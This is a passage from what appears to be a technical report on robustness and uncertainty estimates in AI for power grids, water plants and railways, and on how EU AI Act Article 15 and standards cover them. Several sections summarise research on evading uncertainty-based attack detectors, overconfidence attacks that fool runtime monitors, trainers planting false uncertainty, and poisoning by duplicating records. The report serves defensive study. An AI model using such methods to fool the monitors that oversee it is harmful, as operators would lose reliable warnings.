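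Scher and Trügler consider their method suitable only for models with few inputs. This seems too pessimistic, because the accuracy of a sampled probability depends on the number of samples, not the number of inputs. If 10,000 independent samples all leave the model's answer unchanged, the probability of a change is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence, whether the model has ten inputs or ten thousand. The main difficulty with thousands of inputs is describing how their errors depend on one another.

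### Matching the budget to the fault

A proven worst-case bound also holds for a natural disturbance if the disturbance lies within the set of changes that the proof covers. For a bound of fixed size, this becomes less likely as sensors are added. Suppose engineers scale each sensor reading so that its noise has a standard deviation of 1, and prove that no change with a Euclidean length below 3 can alter the answer. With four sensors, independent normal noise stays below this length about 94% of the time. With 50 sensors, the noise typically has a length of about 7 (√50) and is almost never below 3.

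The theorem that Ford and colleagues used can limit the error rate even when noise goes beyond the certified radius. If engineers can certify a correct answer within a radius r for at least half of the noisy versions of an input, the error rate in that noise is at most Φ(−r/σ). For r = 3 and σ = 1, this is 0.13%, whatever the number of sensors. A certificate for the undisturbed input alone does not give this bound, because the model could still be wrong everywhere outside the certified radius.

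Neither argument covers a dead sensor. If a gauge normally reads 100 with a standard deviation of 1, a drop to zero is a change of 100 standard deviations. A useful budget for this fault would limit how many sensors can fail and let each failed sensor take any value.

Some simple designs meet such a budget exactly. If a controller uses the median of three gauges on the same pipe, a single false reading cannot push the result outside the range of the other two. The same proof applies whether the gauge has failed or an attacker controls it. The guarantee fails if the attacker also controls a second gauge, or if all three drift together.

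## Tests of what uncertainty estimates really measure

Many designs use a model's uncertainty estimate to decide when to hand over to a human, because few models allow a safeguard as simple as taking the median of three gauges, which needs no such estimate. This handover works only if the estimate is high when the model is likely to be wrong.

If the estimate also separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, it can suggest a remedy. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that a human may recognise an object that is unfamiliar to the model, but if the object is hidden from view, another picture is needed.

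### Adding noise and removing data

Nobody can observe how much of a prediction's uncertainty is aleatoric and how much is epistemic, so de Jong and colleagues varied one kind at a time and recorded how the estimates changed.

One experiment randomly swapped the labels of 0% to 100% of the training examples, in steps of 10%. The inputs stayed the same while the labels became less predictable, so only the aleatoric estimate should rise. The other experiment retrained the models on smaller and smaller parts of the data, down to 1%. The labels were no more random than before, so only the epistemic estimate should rise.

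The study used four datasets: two of small images, one of wine measurements and one of brain signals. To get several predictions for each input, it used an ensemble of ten networks and, separately, three methods that need less computation because they make random changes to a single network between runs. It then split the uncertainty in two ways, using the entropy formula for classifiers and the variance formula applied to a network's raw scores before they are turned into probabilities.

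Their overall score is the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE):

UDE = ( |r(A, noise) − 1| + |r(E, data) − 1| + |r(A, data)| + |r(E, noise)| ) / 4

A and E are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. r(A, noise) is the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and the model's error rate as the label noise increases, and r(A, data) is the same correlation when the training set shrinks. A perfect separation of the two uncertainties scores 0. A method that reported the total uncertainty as both estimates would score about 0.5, because all four correlations would be close to 1. The table gives the average UDE over the four datasets.

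| Source of the predictions | Entropy formula | Variance of raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout (switches off random units) | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| DropConnect (switches off random connections) | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout (draws random weights) | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.434 | 0.590 |

Flipout has the best (lowest) average, but even that is closer to 0.5 than to 0. The paper nevertheless names ensembles as the best method. With the entropy formula, each estimate generally rose when it should have, but it also changed when it should have stayed constant.

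The result depended heavily on how the networks were trained. The next table compares two ensembles on CIFAR-10. One consists of networks trained from scratch, and the other of networks that started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and needed only some further training (fine-tuning), which is a common way to build image models.

| | Ideal | From scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate, as label noise grows | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
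| Epistemic estimate, as data shrink | 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Aleatoric estimate, as data shrink | 0 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| Epistemic estimate, as label noise grows | 0 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| UDE | 0 | 0.332 | 0.545 |

In the ensemble trained from scratch, the aleatoric estimate fell as the training data decreased, so it was lowest when the networks had learned least. This is probably because a network can memorise a small training set and then give almost every answer with near certainty. The fine-tuned ensemble did worse than a method that does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Its three networks started from the same weights and hardly disagreed, so its epistemic estimates were very small.

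Results were more encouraging for an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet. Its epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.97 with the error rate as the data shrank and almost none as label noise grew, but its aleatoric estimate still changed strongly with the amount of data.

Some of this leakage comes from the entropy formula. With two classes, the total uncertainty cannot exceed one bit. If every network gives "obstacle" a probability of one half, as in the earlier railway example, the aleatoric part takes up the whole bit and the epistemic part is zero, even if none of the networks was trained on a similar image.

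However, adding label noise should also raise the epistemic estimate somewhat, because a model learns less from noisy data, and the UDE penalises this correct rise. Suppose a forecaster estimates average demand from 100 evenings that vary with a standard deviation of 30 MW. The uncertainty about the average is then 30/√100 = 3 MW. If the standard deviation doubles to 60 MW, the uncertainty about the average doubles too, even though the number of evenings is the same. The UDE also describes whole datasets, whereas an operator has to act on single predictions, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a good score does not guarantee a good split for any one of them.

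### Model errors that look like random noise

Removing data tests only one source of epistemic uncertainty. Another is bias, where a model is wrong in the same way however often engineers retrain it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on the limits of epistemic estimates, that bias ends up in the aleatoric estimate instead of the epistemic one.

The reason lies in how a network learns its variance. It has no access to the true noise, only to the gaps between its predictions and the outcomes, so it learns

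learned variance = true noise variance + (true mean − predicted mean)²

Suppose several networks predict the reading of a tank's level sensor, whose random error has a standard deviation of 5 mm. When the pump starts, the level rises quickly. Training penalises abrupt changes in the networks' output, so they all predict a level 12 mm too low. The average squared error is then 5² + 12² = 169 mm², and each network learns a standard deviation of 13 mm. The variance formula counts all of this variance as aleatoric. The networks agree, so the epistemic estimate is close to zero. An engineer who trusted the split would buy a better sensor, although most of the error comes from the model.

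Jiménez and colleagues produced this effect with an ensemble on artificial data. One part of the data had almost no noise but followed a curve that was hard to learn. The ensemble failed to fit the curve there, greatly overestimated the noise and reported little epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues found the same problem in a real dataset.

An ensemble also misses uncertainty that comes from the choice of training data. Its networks usually learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples, so their disagreement does not show how the forecast would change if the utility had recorded different years. To measure this, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the same artificial source and trained ten networks on each. The predictions varied more across these 200 networks than within an ordinary ensemble of ten. The other methods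 they tested, including ensembles trained on resampled data, also underestimated epistemic uncertainty.

They advise engineers to test for bias separately, use several methods, and treat an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that better data or models could remove. The first two recommendations are sound. The third is riskier because the estimates that rose with label noise in de Jong and colleagues' experiments may have been too high.

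### Estimates that rise and fall together

*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on language-model agents, cites further evidence against the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from many different methods had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The two kinds of estimate were also about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, a task meant for epistemic estimates, and at predicting where human labellers would disagree, a task meant for aleatoric ones.

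A high correlation alone does not prove that the split has failed. For railway images in fog, for example, both true uncertainties can be high, so accurate estimates of them would also be correlated. De Jong and colleagues prove this formally and regard correlation as an invalid test. Their experiments instead change one uncertainty at a time. They still found leakage in most cases, so the sceptics seem largely right about current methods, even if the correlations were weak evidence.

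Researchers also disagree about what the estimates should measure. For example, if only two railway models still fit the data and they flatly contradict each other about an obstacle, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when defined as disagreement among models, but close to its minimum when defined as the number of models that still fit the data. When it is defined as distance from the training data, it cannot be determined without more information. Researchers also disagree about whether bias is aleatoric, because more data would not remove it from the chosen type of model, or epistemic, because a better type of model would remove it.

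### Systems that can ask questions

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is hardest to apply to a system that can gather more information before it answers. Suppose a grid operator asks a language-model assistant whether it is safe to switch off a line tomorrow, but doesn't mention how long the line will be off. The answer depends on that duration. Training could not supply this fact, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the assistant could remove the uncertainty by asking one question, so it is also reducible. Kirchhof and colleagues follow an earlier argument from engineering that the label for an uncertainty depends on what the modeller intends to reduce.

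They suggest different concepts for such systems. Underspecification uncertainty arises when the user has left out information or has not made the task clear, and the system should reduce it by asking. It should then describe any remaining uncertainty in words, saying which answers are still possible, why it cannot choose between them, and what information would help. For example, telling a user that a line is safe to switch off for two hours but perhaps not for six is more useful than giving a confidence of 70%.

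These are research proposals, and the paper does not test whether they help people make better decisions. It cites a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google searches were ambiguous. It also cites a test in which GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k detected ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, when guessing would have achieved 50%. That model is very old, so the result is a poor guide to current assistants. A system that asks too many questions could lose the user's attention, which matters in a control room during an emergency.

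Kirchhof and colleagues accept that numbers are better when another program has to use the output, since a program can easily compare a number with a threshold. A runtime monitor is one such program.

### Ranking cases by risk

The strongest defence of uncertainty estimates is that many uses don't require them to separate types of uncertainty cleanly or to be the right size. If staff have time to check only 20 of 1,000 predictions, the estimates only have to rank the riskiest ones first. If every reported standard deviation were half the true one, the ranking would be the same, but a reserve calculated from those values would be much too small.

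Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, show that such a ranking can work. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then mixed in images of letters, which it could only get wrong. Its predictions for the letters generally had higher entropy than those for the digits. Keeping only the predictions with the lowest entropy removed most of the letters, and accuracy on the rest was high.

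A wrong split does not necessarily make the ranking wrong either. In the tank example, the networks attribute 13 mm of error to the wrong cause, but the total is right, so a monitor that ranked predictions by total uncertainty would still flag the moments when the pump starts. The total is right because the training data include many pump starts, from which the networks could learn the size of their errors. There are no past errors to learn from for an unprecedented heat wave, and if all the networks extrapolate in the same way, the ranking fails too.

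### Detecting attacks by their uncertainty

Researchers hoped to use the same ranking to detect attacks. An adversarial example is an unusual input, so a model's uncertainty about it should be high.

Ledda describes a 2017 detector that ran a network many times on each image while randomly switching off half the units in each layer, and rejected the image if the predictions varied too much. On CIFAR-10, it caught 96% of adversarial examples and wrongly rejected 1% of ordinary images. Other researchers then designed an attack that also lowered the variation between runs. It got past the detector 98% of the time, though it needed unusually large changes to the images.

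Even an attacker who ignores the detector can evade it more often by making larger changes to the image. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example has a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary or noisy image; guessing gives 0.5. For PGD attacks on handwritten digits, the AUC of the epistemic estimate was 0.93 when each pixel could change by up to 12% of the brightness range, but only 0.63 when the limit was 30%.

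This happens because a small change moves the image just across the boundary between two classes, where the network's answer is unstable. A larger change can move it far into the wrong class, where the answer is stable again. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, stays near the boundary, and the AUC for it was similar at both budgets (0.89 and 0.91). On CIFAR-10, the larger budget made PGD attacks easier to detect, but that budget was only 4%, so the attacks may not have reached the stable region.

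Tuna and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which compares the network's internal activity with what is typical for the predicted class. The combined detector reached an AUC of 0.99 against PGD at the 30% budget. But they trained the second measure on adversarial examples from a very similar attack, and none of their attacks tried to evade the detector. The earlier 96% result did not hold up once someone designed an attack against it.

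In later work, Tuna, Catak and Eskil used the epistemic estimate to guide an attack. This raised its success rate from 83.0% to 90.1% on pictures of clothing, and by about two percentage points on two other datasets.

In some models, uncertainty does not rise under attack. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) ran three standard attacks on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, changing each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. On most of 16 datasets, both CLIP's accuracy and its uncertainty fell. The attacks were designed only to cause wrong answers, but CLIP also gave those answers with more confidence than it had given the right ones. The paper proposes a training method that largely corrects this.

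### Attacks on the estimate itself

Ledda studied attackers who want to falsify the uncertainty estimate, regardless of whether the prediction is right. An overconfidence attack lowers the estimate so that nobody checks a bad prediction. An underconfidence attack raises it so that staff waste time checking good predictions or stop using the system. This could also overload the people who answer requests for help, as the San Francisco power cut overloaded Waymo's remote staff.

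The experiments tested only overconfidence attacks by an attacker who had full knowledge of the model and could change each colour value by one to eight brightness steps. The attacks targeted dropout, an ensemble of five networks, and DUQ, a faster method that runs one network once and measures how far the image's features are from those typical of the nearest class.

On familiar CIFAR-10 images, attacks aimed only at the uncertainty estimate greatly reduced it without lowering accuracy, so an operator monitoring accuracy would not have noticed them. At the full attack budget, the variance among the ensemble's predictions fell to the order of one millionth. For networks also trained with dropout, the variance started at a similar level and fell to about one ten-thousandth.

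Ledda then mixed 600 familiar images with 900 from classes that the networks had not learned. Without an attack, all the methods tended to reject the unfamiliar images first. As the attack on the unfamiliar images grew stronger, the order reversed, so the filter discarded good predictions and kept bad ones, which is worse than random choice. DUQ's estimates got worse after even small changes, but it did not fail completely.

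Ensembles were the least robust of the methods, which is surprising because they are widely trusted. They may be easier to attack because the attacker only has to find a change that works on five fixed networks, whereas dropout creates a different random version of the network for every run. Ledda suggests that a larger ensemble might be more robust but would need more computing power. Weather forecasts may have the same weakness if an attack on GenCast's input moves all the ensemble members together.

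Ledda also attacked a network that labels every pixel of a photograph, as the railway track detector does. Its uncertainty was normally high around the edges of objects and where it had missed an object. The most effective attack made the network label nearly everything as background, with low uncertainty throughout. The same attack on a track detector would erase the track from its output, which a simple plausibility check could catch. An attack that hid only a distant obstacle would be more dangerous, but attempts to impose labels other than background reduced the uncertainty less.

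Arce and colleagues tried both to raise the entropy of digits and to lower that of letters. With a change of length 0.5, they nearly eliminated the difference in entropy between the two. Such a change, spread evenly over the 784 pixels, would alter each by less than 2% if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters, probably because an image only has to be near a decision boundary to have high entropy, whereas low entropy requires nearly all versions of the network to agree. An attacker may therefore find it easier to overwhelm a control room with doubtful cases than to make a doubtful case look certain.

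They also tested how much an attacker needs to know, using a model that predicts wine quality from 11 measurements. An attacker who had the training data but didn't know the network's design could shift the prediction almost as well as one who knew everything. The attack was considerably weaker when the attacker had access to only the seven least informative measurements. It would therefore make sense for a plant to protect its most influential sensors first.

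Adversarial training does not reliably protect uncertainty estimates from attack. In one experiment in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), attacks aimed at entropy did more harm to an adversarially trained model than to an undefended one at every attack strength. A model that passes standard attack tests may therefore still have an easily manipulated uncertainty estimate.

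### Tampering before the system is in use

Whoever trains a model can also falsify its uncertainty estimates without altering any later input. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that a trainer can make a classifier artificially uncertain about chosen inputs while its answers stay correct. A supplier could use this to make a system refuse certain customers and blame the refusals on caution. An accuracy test alone would not reveal the manipulation. A cryptographic proof that the network ran correctly would not reveal it either, because the false uncertainty is part of the network.

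Somebody who can edit the training data may be able to do something similar. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) studies attackers who delete or copy records to make a model more or less certain about a chosen effect. Copying records can make the model more certain because it counts each copy as new evidence, even though the copy adds no information. In the earlier example, an average over 100 evenings is uncertain by 3 MW. If each evening appears four times, the calculation uses 400 records and the uncertainty falls to 30/√400 = 1.5 MW. A database error that duplicates records would have the same effect, so utilities should check for copies even if they don't expect an attack.

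### Conformal sets under attack

Conformal prediction depends less on the model's own estimate, because it sets its margins from past errors. For a classifier, it produces a set of labels, such as "obstacle" alone or "obstacle or clear track", that contains the right label in, say, 90% of cases. This coverage guarantee requires new inputs to be exchangeable with past ones, so it does not apply to an attacker's inputs. In tests on CIFAR-10, *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) found that ordinary conformal sets lost their coverage under attack, while specially designed robust sets kept it.

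*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) describes how to make prediction sets that allow for attacks of limited size. Each label has a score that is low if the label fits the image, and an ordinary set includes every label with a score up to a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and engineers can prove that no attack within the size limit moves a score by more than 0.15. If an attacker raises the score for "obstacle" from 0.70 to 0.85, the ordinary set leaves that label out. A robust set includes every label with a score up to 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95, so it still includes "obstacle".

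Engineers can use the same bound to estimate how far the coverage of an ordinary set might fall under attack. A label with an undisturbed score of 0.65 or less will stay in the set whatever the attacker does within the budget. If the right label meets this condition in 78% of test cases, coverage on similar cases under attack should be at least about 78%, compared with 90% without an attack.

Robust prediction sets are larger, and a set that always contained both "obstacle" and "clear track" would be correct but useless to a train. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial training makes the sets smaller, so it can help here even though it does not reliably protect an entropy estimate. The paper also gives conditions under which coverage stays within a chosen tolerance. Such guarantees depend on assumptions about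 the attack's strength, and no one can tell from the set alone whether an attack is stronger than assumed.

### What an operator can conclude from a low reading

When nobody is tampering with a system, a low uncertainty reading can justify acting without a second check, provided that engineers have measured how often predictions with low readings are wrong. If 1,500 independent test cases with low readings contain no errors, the error rate for such cases is below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds even if the estimate is the wrong size or does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but it applies only to new cases that resemble the test cases. A low reading is poor evidence of that resemblance, because networks can make the same mistake on an unfamiliar input and therefore agree.

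A low reading is also poor evidence that the input is genuine. Suppose one input in 100 comes from an attacker, and the 2017 detector performs as published, accepting 99% of ordinary images.

| | Adversarial examples accepted | Chance that an accepted input is adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker ignores the detector | 4% | 0.04% |
| Attacker targets the detector | 98% | 1% |

A low reading reduces the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.04% if the attacker ignores the detector, but leaves it at about 1% if the attacker targets the detector. The operator usually does not know which kind of attacker to expect, and for a power grid it would be unwise to assume that the attacker will ignore the detector.

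A high uncertainty estimate is a good reason to check a prediction, but it does not reliably identify the cause. Operators should not assume that another sensor will help with uncertainty labelled aleatoric, or that more training data will help with uncertainty labelled epistemic. A low estimate also cannot safely overrule other warnings. For example, a demand-forecasting system could hand over to staff whenever a separate thermometer shows a temperature outside the range of its training data, even if its networks agree closely.

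## What European law and technical standards require

The EU's AI Act will require the providers of some AI systems to protect those systems against faults and attacks. It has no explicit rule about the uncertainty estimates that operators use to decide whether to trust a prediction. The European Parliament and Council (2024) adopted the Act to set uniform AI rules across the EU. Most of its duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The duties described in this section fall mainly on the provider, usually the company that developed the system.

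### The five paragraphs of Article 15

Article 15 contains the Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:

- Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of all three throughout the system's life.
- Paragraph 2 asks the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement.
- Paragraph 3 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use.
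- Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may use backups and fail-safe plans for this. Systems that keep learning in use also need protection against feedback loops.
- Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change the system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must guard against manipulated training data, manipulated pretrained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

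The water-plant detectors discussed earlier could create a feedback loop if they retrained on every reading they had not flagged, because they would learn to treat missed faults as normal.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in Article 15 and finds that it addresses a broader range of AI-specific risks than the Act's other articles on high-risk systems. None of the eight specifies a numerical value. The Act's recitals, the introductory notes that explain its purpose, give some guidance. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces recital 74, which says the appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, but does not provide the pass thresholds that the grid experiment lacked.

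### Accidents in one paragraph, attacks in another

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraphs 4 and 5 as dividing failures by cause, with accidental causes under robustness (paragraph 4) and deliberate ones under cybersecurity (paragraph 5). On this reading, paragraph 4 covers a dead sensor or fog in front of a train's camera, and paragraph 5 covers the attack on GenCast's input. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, usually call resistance to adversarial examples a form of robustness.

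Nolte and colleagues point out that the division also conflicts with the EU's older Cybersecurity Act. That act's definition of cybersecurity covers more than deliberate attacks, so a failed data link could be a cybersecurity matter under it but a robustness matter under the other law.

Nolte and colleagues also point out that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but simply "resilient" against attacks. Read literally, this makes the duty on attacks stricter, which would be odd because no known image network withstands small deliberate changes nearly as well as human vision does. A sensible reading would rely on the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1, which applies to both faults and attacks. The words "where appropriate" in paragraph 5 also leave room for a reasoned exclusion, such as the safe.trAIn team's written argument that adversarial examples were a negligible risk to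 their train.

The duties apply to the whole AI system, whereas researchers mostly test the model inside it. A system can be robust even if its model is not, for example if a simpler controller takes over whenever a sensor fails. A system with a well-tested model can still be vulnerable, for example if the model receives readings from a badly secured network. A model's accuracy under attack on a standard set of images is therefore weak evidence that the system meets either duty.

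Some deliberate acts fit neither paragraph well. Suppose tampering like that suspected at Charles de Gaulle airport causes an error in an AI forecast. The person responsible acted deliberately but was not trying to alter the AI system and may not have known it existed. Paragraph 4 seems the better fit because the false reading is an error in the system's environment.

A supplier that trains a model to report false uncertainty, as described in the previous section, is also hard to classify, because it is not obviously an "unauthorised third party" and may even be the provider that bears the duties.

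### Predictive uncertainty

Article 15 does not mention predictive uncertainty, confidence or calibration. Paragraph 3 comes closest by requiring a statement of accuracy, but readers can learn little from that about the quality of an uncertainty estimate. Suppose two demand forecasters both make normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 30 MW, so each is wrong by about 24 MW on average. The first gives 90% intervals of 49 MW on either side of its forecast, which contain about 90% of outcomes. The second gives 90% intervals of 20 MW on either side, which contain only about half of outcomes. If the providers report average error, both will state the same accuracy.

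*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) interprets Article 15 of the Act as requiring "uncertainty management". The paper translates the Act into concrete checks, including whether a model's confidence scores match its performance. This check comes from an audit manual by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. The paper states that some of its requirements are reasonably derived from the Act and are not explicit obligations.

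The calibration check is useful, and a regulator could reasonably ask for it, but a provider who skipped it could reply that Article 15 doesn't mention it. Even a provider who did the check might run it only over a whole year of data, which would not reveal bad intervals during a heat wave.

Article 10 addresses part of the problem by requiring training data to be relevant and representative, which should reduce epistemic uncertainty. However, a dataset can represent ordinary winters and still contain no day like the one that surprised PJM in December 2022. Article 14 requires that the people supervising a system can understand its limitations and intervene. They can hardly do so without knowing when its predictions are unreliable, so Article 14 may be a stronger legal basis for uncertainty estimates than Article 15.

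Paragraph 4 also does not clearly cover conditions unlike the past, because a heat wave, for example, is not an error, a fault or an inconsistency. Recital 75 adds "unexpected situations" to the list, as Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues note in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025). A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself.

### Which systems, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it serves a use listed in Annex III, or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for both groups because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council issued its final version as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July 2026.

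| Why the system is high-risk | Date from which the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Product or safety component under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The first of these dates is 16 months later than the original one of 2 August 2026.

The same amendment narrows the term "safety component", which is likely to matter for many infrastructure systems. Under its recitals, a system has a safety function if its intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system intended only for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience has no such function.

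This keeps harmless tools out of the high-risk class, but it makes classification depend heavily on how the provider describes the tool. For example, one company might sell a grid assistant to protect against overloaded lines, and another might sell a similar assistant to reduce the cost of relieving congestion. The first has a safety function and the second may not, although the same wrong suggestion from either could contribute to a blackout. A demand forecaster could raise the same question. Its stated purpose is usually efficient scheduling, but a forecast that is far too low can leave the grid short of reserve.

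According to the European Parliament and Council, outside assessment of the systems listed in Annex III currently applies only to biometric ones, such as those that recognise faces. Providers of the other listed systems will therefore assess their own compliance, which makes clear tests more important.

Many systems will also remain outside the rules for years. If at least one unit of a type and model was lawfully on the market before the Act's cut-off date, the provider may keep selling identical units without new obligations until the design changes significantly. Infrastructure equipment often stays in service for decades, so this exemption could matter more there than for consumer products. It might also discourage improvements, because a provider that retrained a detector to withstand attacks would have to meet all the high-risk requirements if the retraining counted as a significant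 change. The recitals do not make clear whether retraining alone would count.

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products under Section B of Annex I. Instead, the laws for each sector will eventually include requirements that correspond to the Act's Articles 8 to 15. In civil aviation, for example, the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules. The amendment moves machinery into Section B, with corresponding rules due to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act also amended the EU's laws on rail interoperability and motor vehicle approval, so the driverless trains and cars discussed earlier seem likely to meet Article 15 through their own sector's rules.

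### The standards that should supply the numbers

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are voluntary, but if a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, agreed in May 2023 to write the standards and had a deadline of 30 April 2025. According to Tamponi and colleagues, they had 25 projects in progress by late 2025 and expected to finish in early 2026. In June 2026, the EU legislators still gave delayed standards as a reason for postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

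ISO/IEC 24029, the main international series of standards on robustness, deals with neural networks. Part 1 is an overview that defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no real system can do. In late 2025 it was the only international standard on robustness that the European bodies had adopted. Part 2 describes formal methods, and a planned Part 3 is to cover methods for assessing adversarial robustness and distribution shift.

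Part 1 distinguishes statistical, formal and empirical methods. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Statistical methods compare performance on disturbed inputs with performance on an undisturbed reference set:

performance on reference set − performance on disturbed set ≤ permitted drop

This test can favour the worse system. Suppose one obstacle detector finds 95% of obstacles in clear weather and 85% in fog, while another finds 80% and 78%. If the permitted drop is five percentage points, the first fails and the second passes, although the first finds more obstacles in fog. A standard for safety applications therefore also needs a minimum level of performance under each disturbance, as Schnitzer and colleagues propose for the track detector.

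Formal methods prove a property for every input in a defined range, as the certificates discussed earlier do for small changes. Suppose a controller computes the score 2a − b from two gauges and opens a relief valve if the score falls below 6.5. The gauges read a = 5 and b = 3, and each may be wrong by up to 0.1. The lowest possible score is 2 × 4.9 − 3.1 = 6.7, so no error within the tolerance can open the valve. If each gauge may be wrong by up to 0.2, the lowest score is 2 × 4.8 − 3.2 = 6.4, and the proof fails. As with a certificate, the proof covers both accidental and deliberate errors, but only up to the assumed tolerance. Tamponi and colleagues note that formal methods in general depend on restrictive assumptions.

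The series covers only neural networks, so it would not apply to EDF's additive demand model, even though that model made large errors during the 2020 lockdown.

### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues argue that no general standard can solve this problem alone, because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. Anyone who claims that a system is robust has to specify which aspect of its performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it must withstand ("robustness to what"). The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

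In two studies, researchers tested neural networks that recognise disease in medical images. One study tested a kidney cancer system against six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths. The other used X-rays from a Chinese hospital to train a system to detect signs of tuberculosis, then tested it on American X-rays. Both measured how well the network still separated sick from healthy patients, but a good result on one kind of test would be almost no evidence of a good result on the other. A general statement that either system was robust would hide this difference.

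The same two questions lead to very different requirements for the infrastructure systems in this report:

| System | Robustness of what | Robustness to what |
|---|---|---|
| Grid control agent | Keeping the grid running to the end of the period | Missing or inflated readings when the grid is under strain |
| Track detector | Recognising the distant part of the track | Fog, low sun and dirt on the lens |
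| Demand forecast | Share of outcomes inside the stated interval | Weather outside the range of the training data |

As the demand forecast shows, this approach can also fill the Act's gap on uncertainty if calibration is the property that must stay stable. Tamponi and colleagues do not include calibration, because they define robustness as stable predictive performance under small changes to the input. Their definition would also leave out a dead sensor, which is not a small change.

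Systems that act repeatedly are harder to describe in this way. Gardhouse and colleagues find that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poorly suited to AI agents, although robustness comes closest to what matters. A grid agent can take the correct action in a high share of cases and still cause a blackout with a single wrong one.

Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared terms and principles, with more specific ones for each field. Each field would have a list of relevant disturbances, and a public repository would collect recommended tests, their limits and providers' experience with them. In its request to the standards bodies, the EU supports part of this proposal by allowing requirements for particular fields and asking for at least a range of technical options. The Commission's Joint Research Centre instead wants a few general requirements that are still clear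 enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues think this is hardly feasible, and the long delays somewhat support that view.

A list of disturbances for each field would help a small water company that cannot afford its own research. But it would cover only disturbances already recognised, and providers have little reason to publish the tests their systems failed. The list would need independent contributors, including people whose job is to attack systems.

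### Security rules and general frameworks

A provider can meet part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. A product that fulfils that law's essential requirements also counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

This condition matters because ordinary security measures can leave a model exposed. A water plant might install every software update and control access carefully, but its detector could still accept falsified readings from one compromised sensor. A declaration covering only updates and access would not show that anyone had tested the detector against adversarial examples.

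Broader frameworks are even less specific. The US standards institute NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Buscemi and colleagues observe that the NIST framework gives high-level guidance and does not follow the EU's legal obligations, and that ISO/IEC 42001 covers processes without specifying how to verify compliance with the Act. An infrastructure operator could use them to assign responsibilities, but would have to find the tests elsewhere.

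The table shows how far the main European rules and the planned standard cover the four stressors.

| | Natural perturbation | Adversarial perturbation | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 (data) | errors in training data | not its subject | not mentioned | partly, through representative data |
| Article 15(3) (stated accuracy) | not mentioned | not mentioned | only as part of the total error | only as part of the total error |
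| Article 15(4) (robustness) | yes | no | not mentioned | arguably, through "unexpected situations" in recital 75 |
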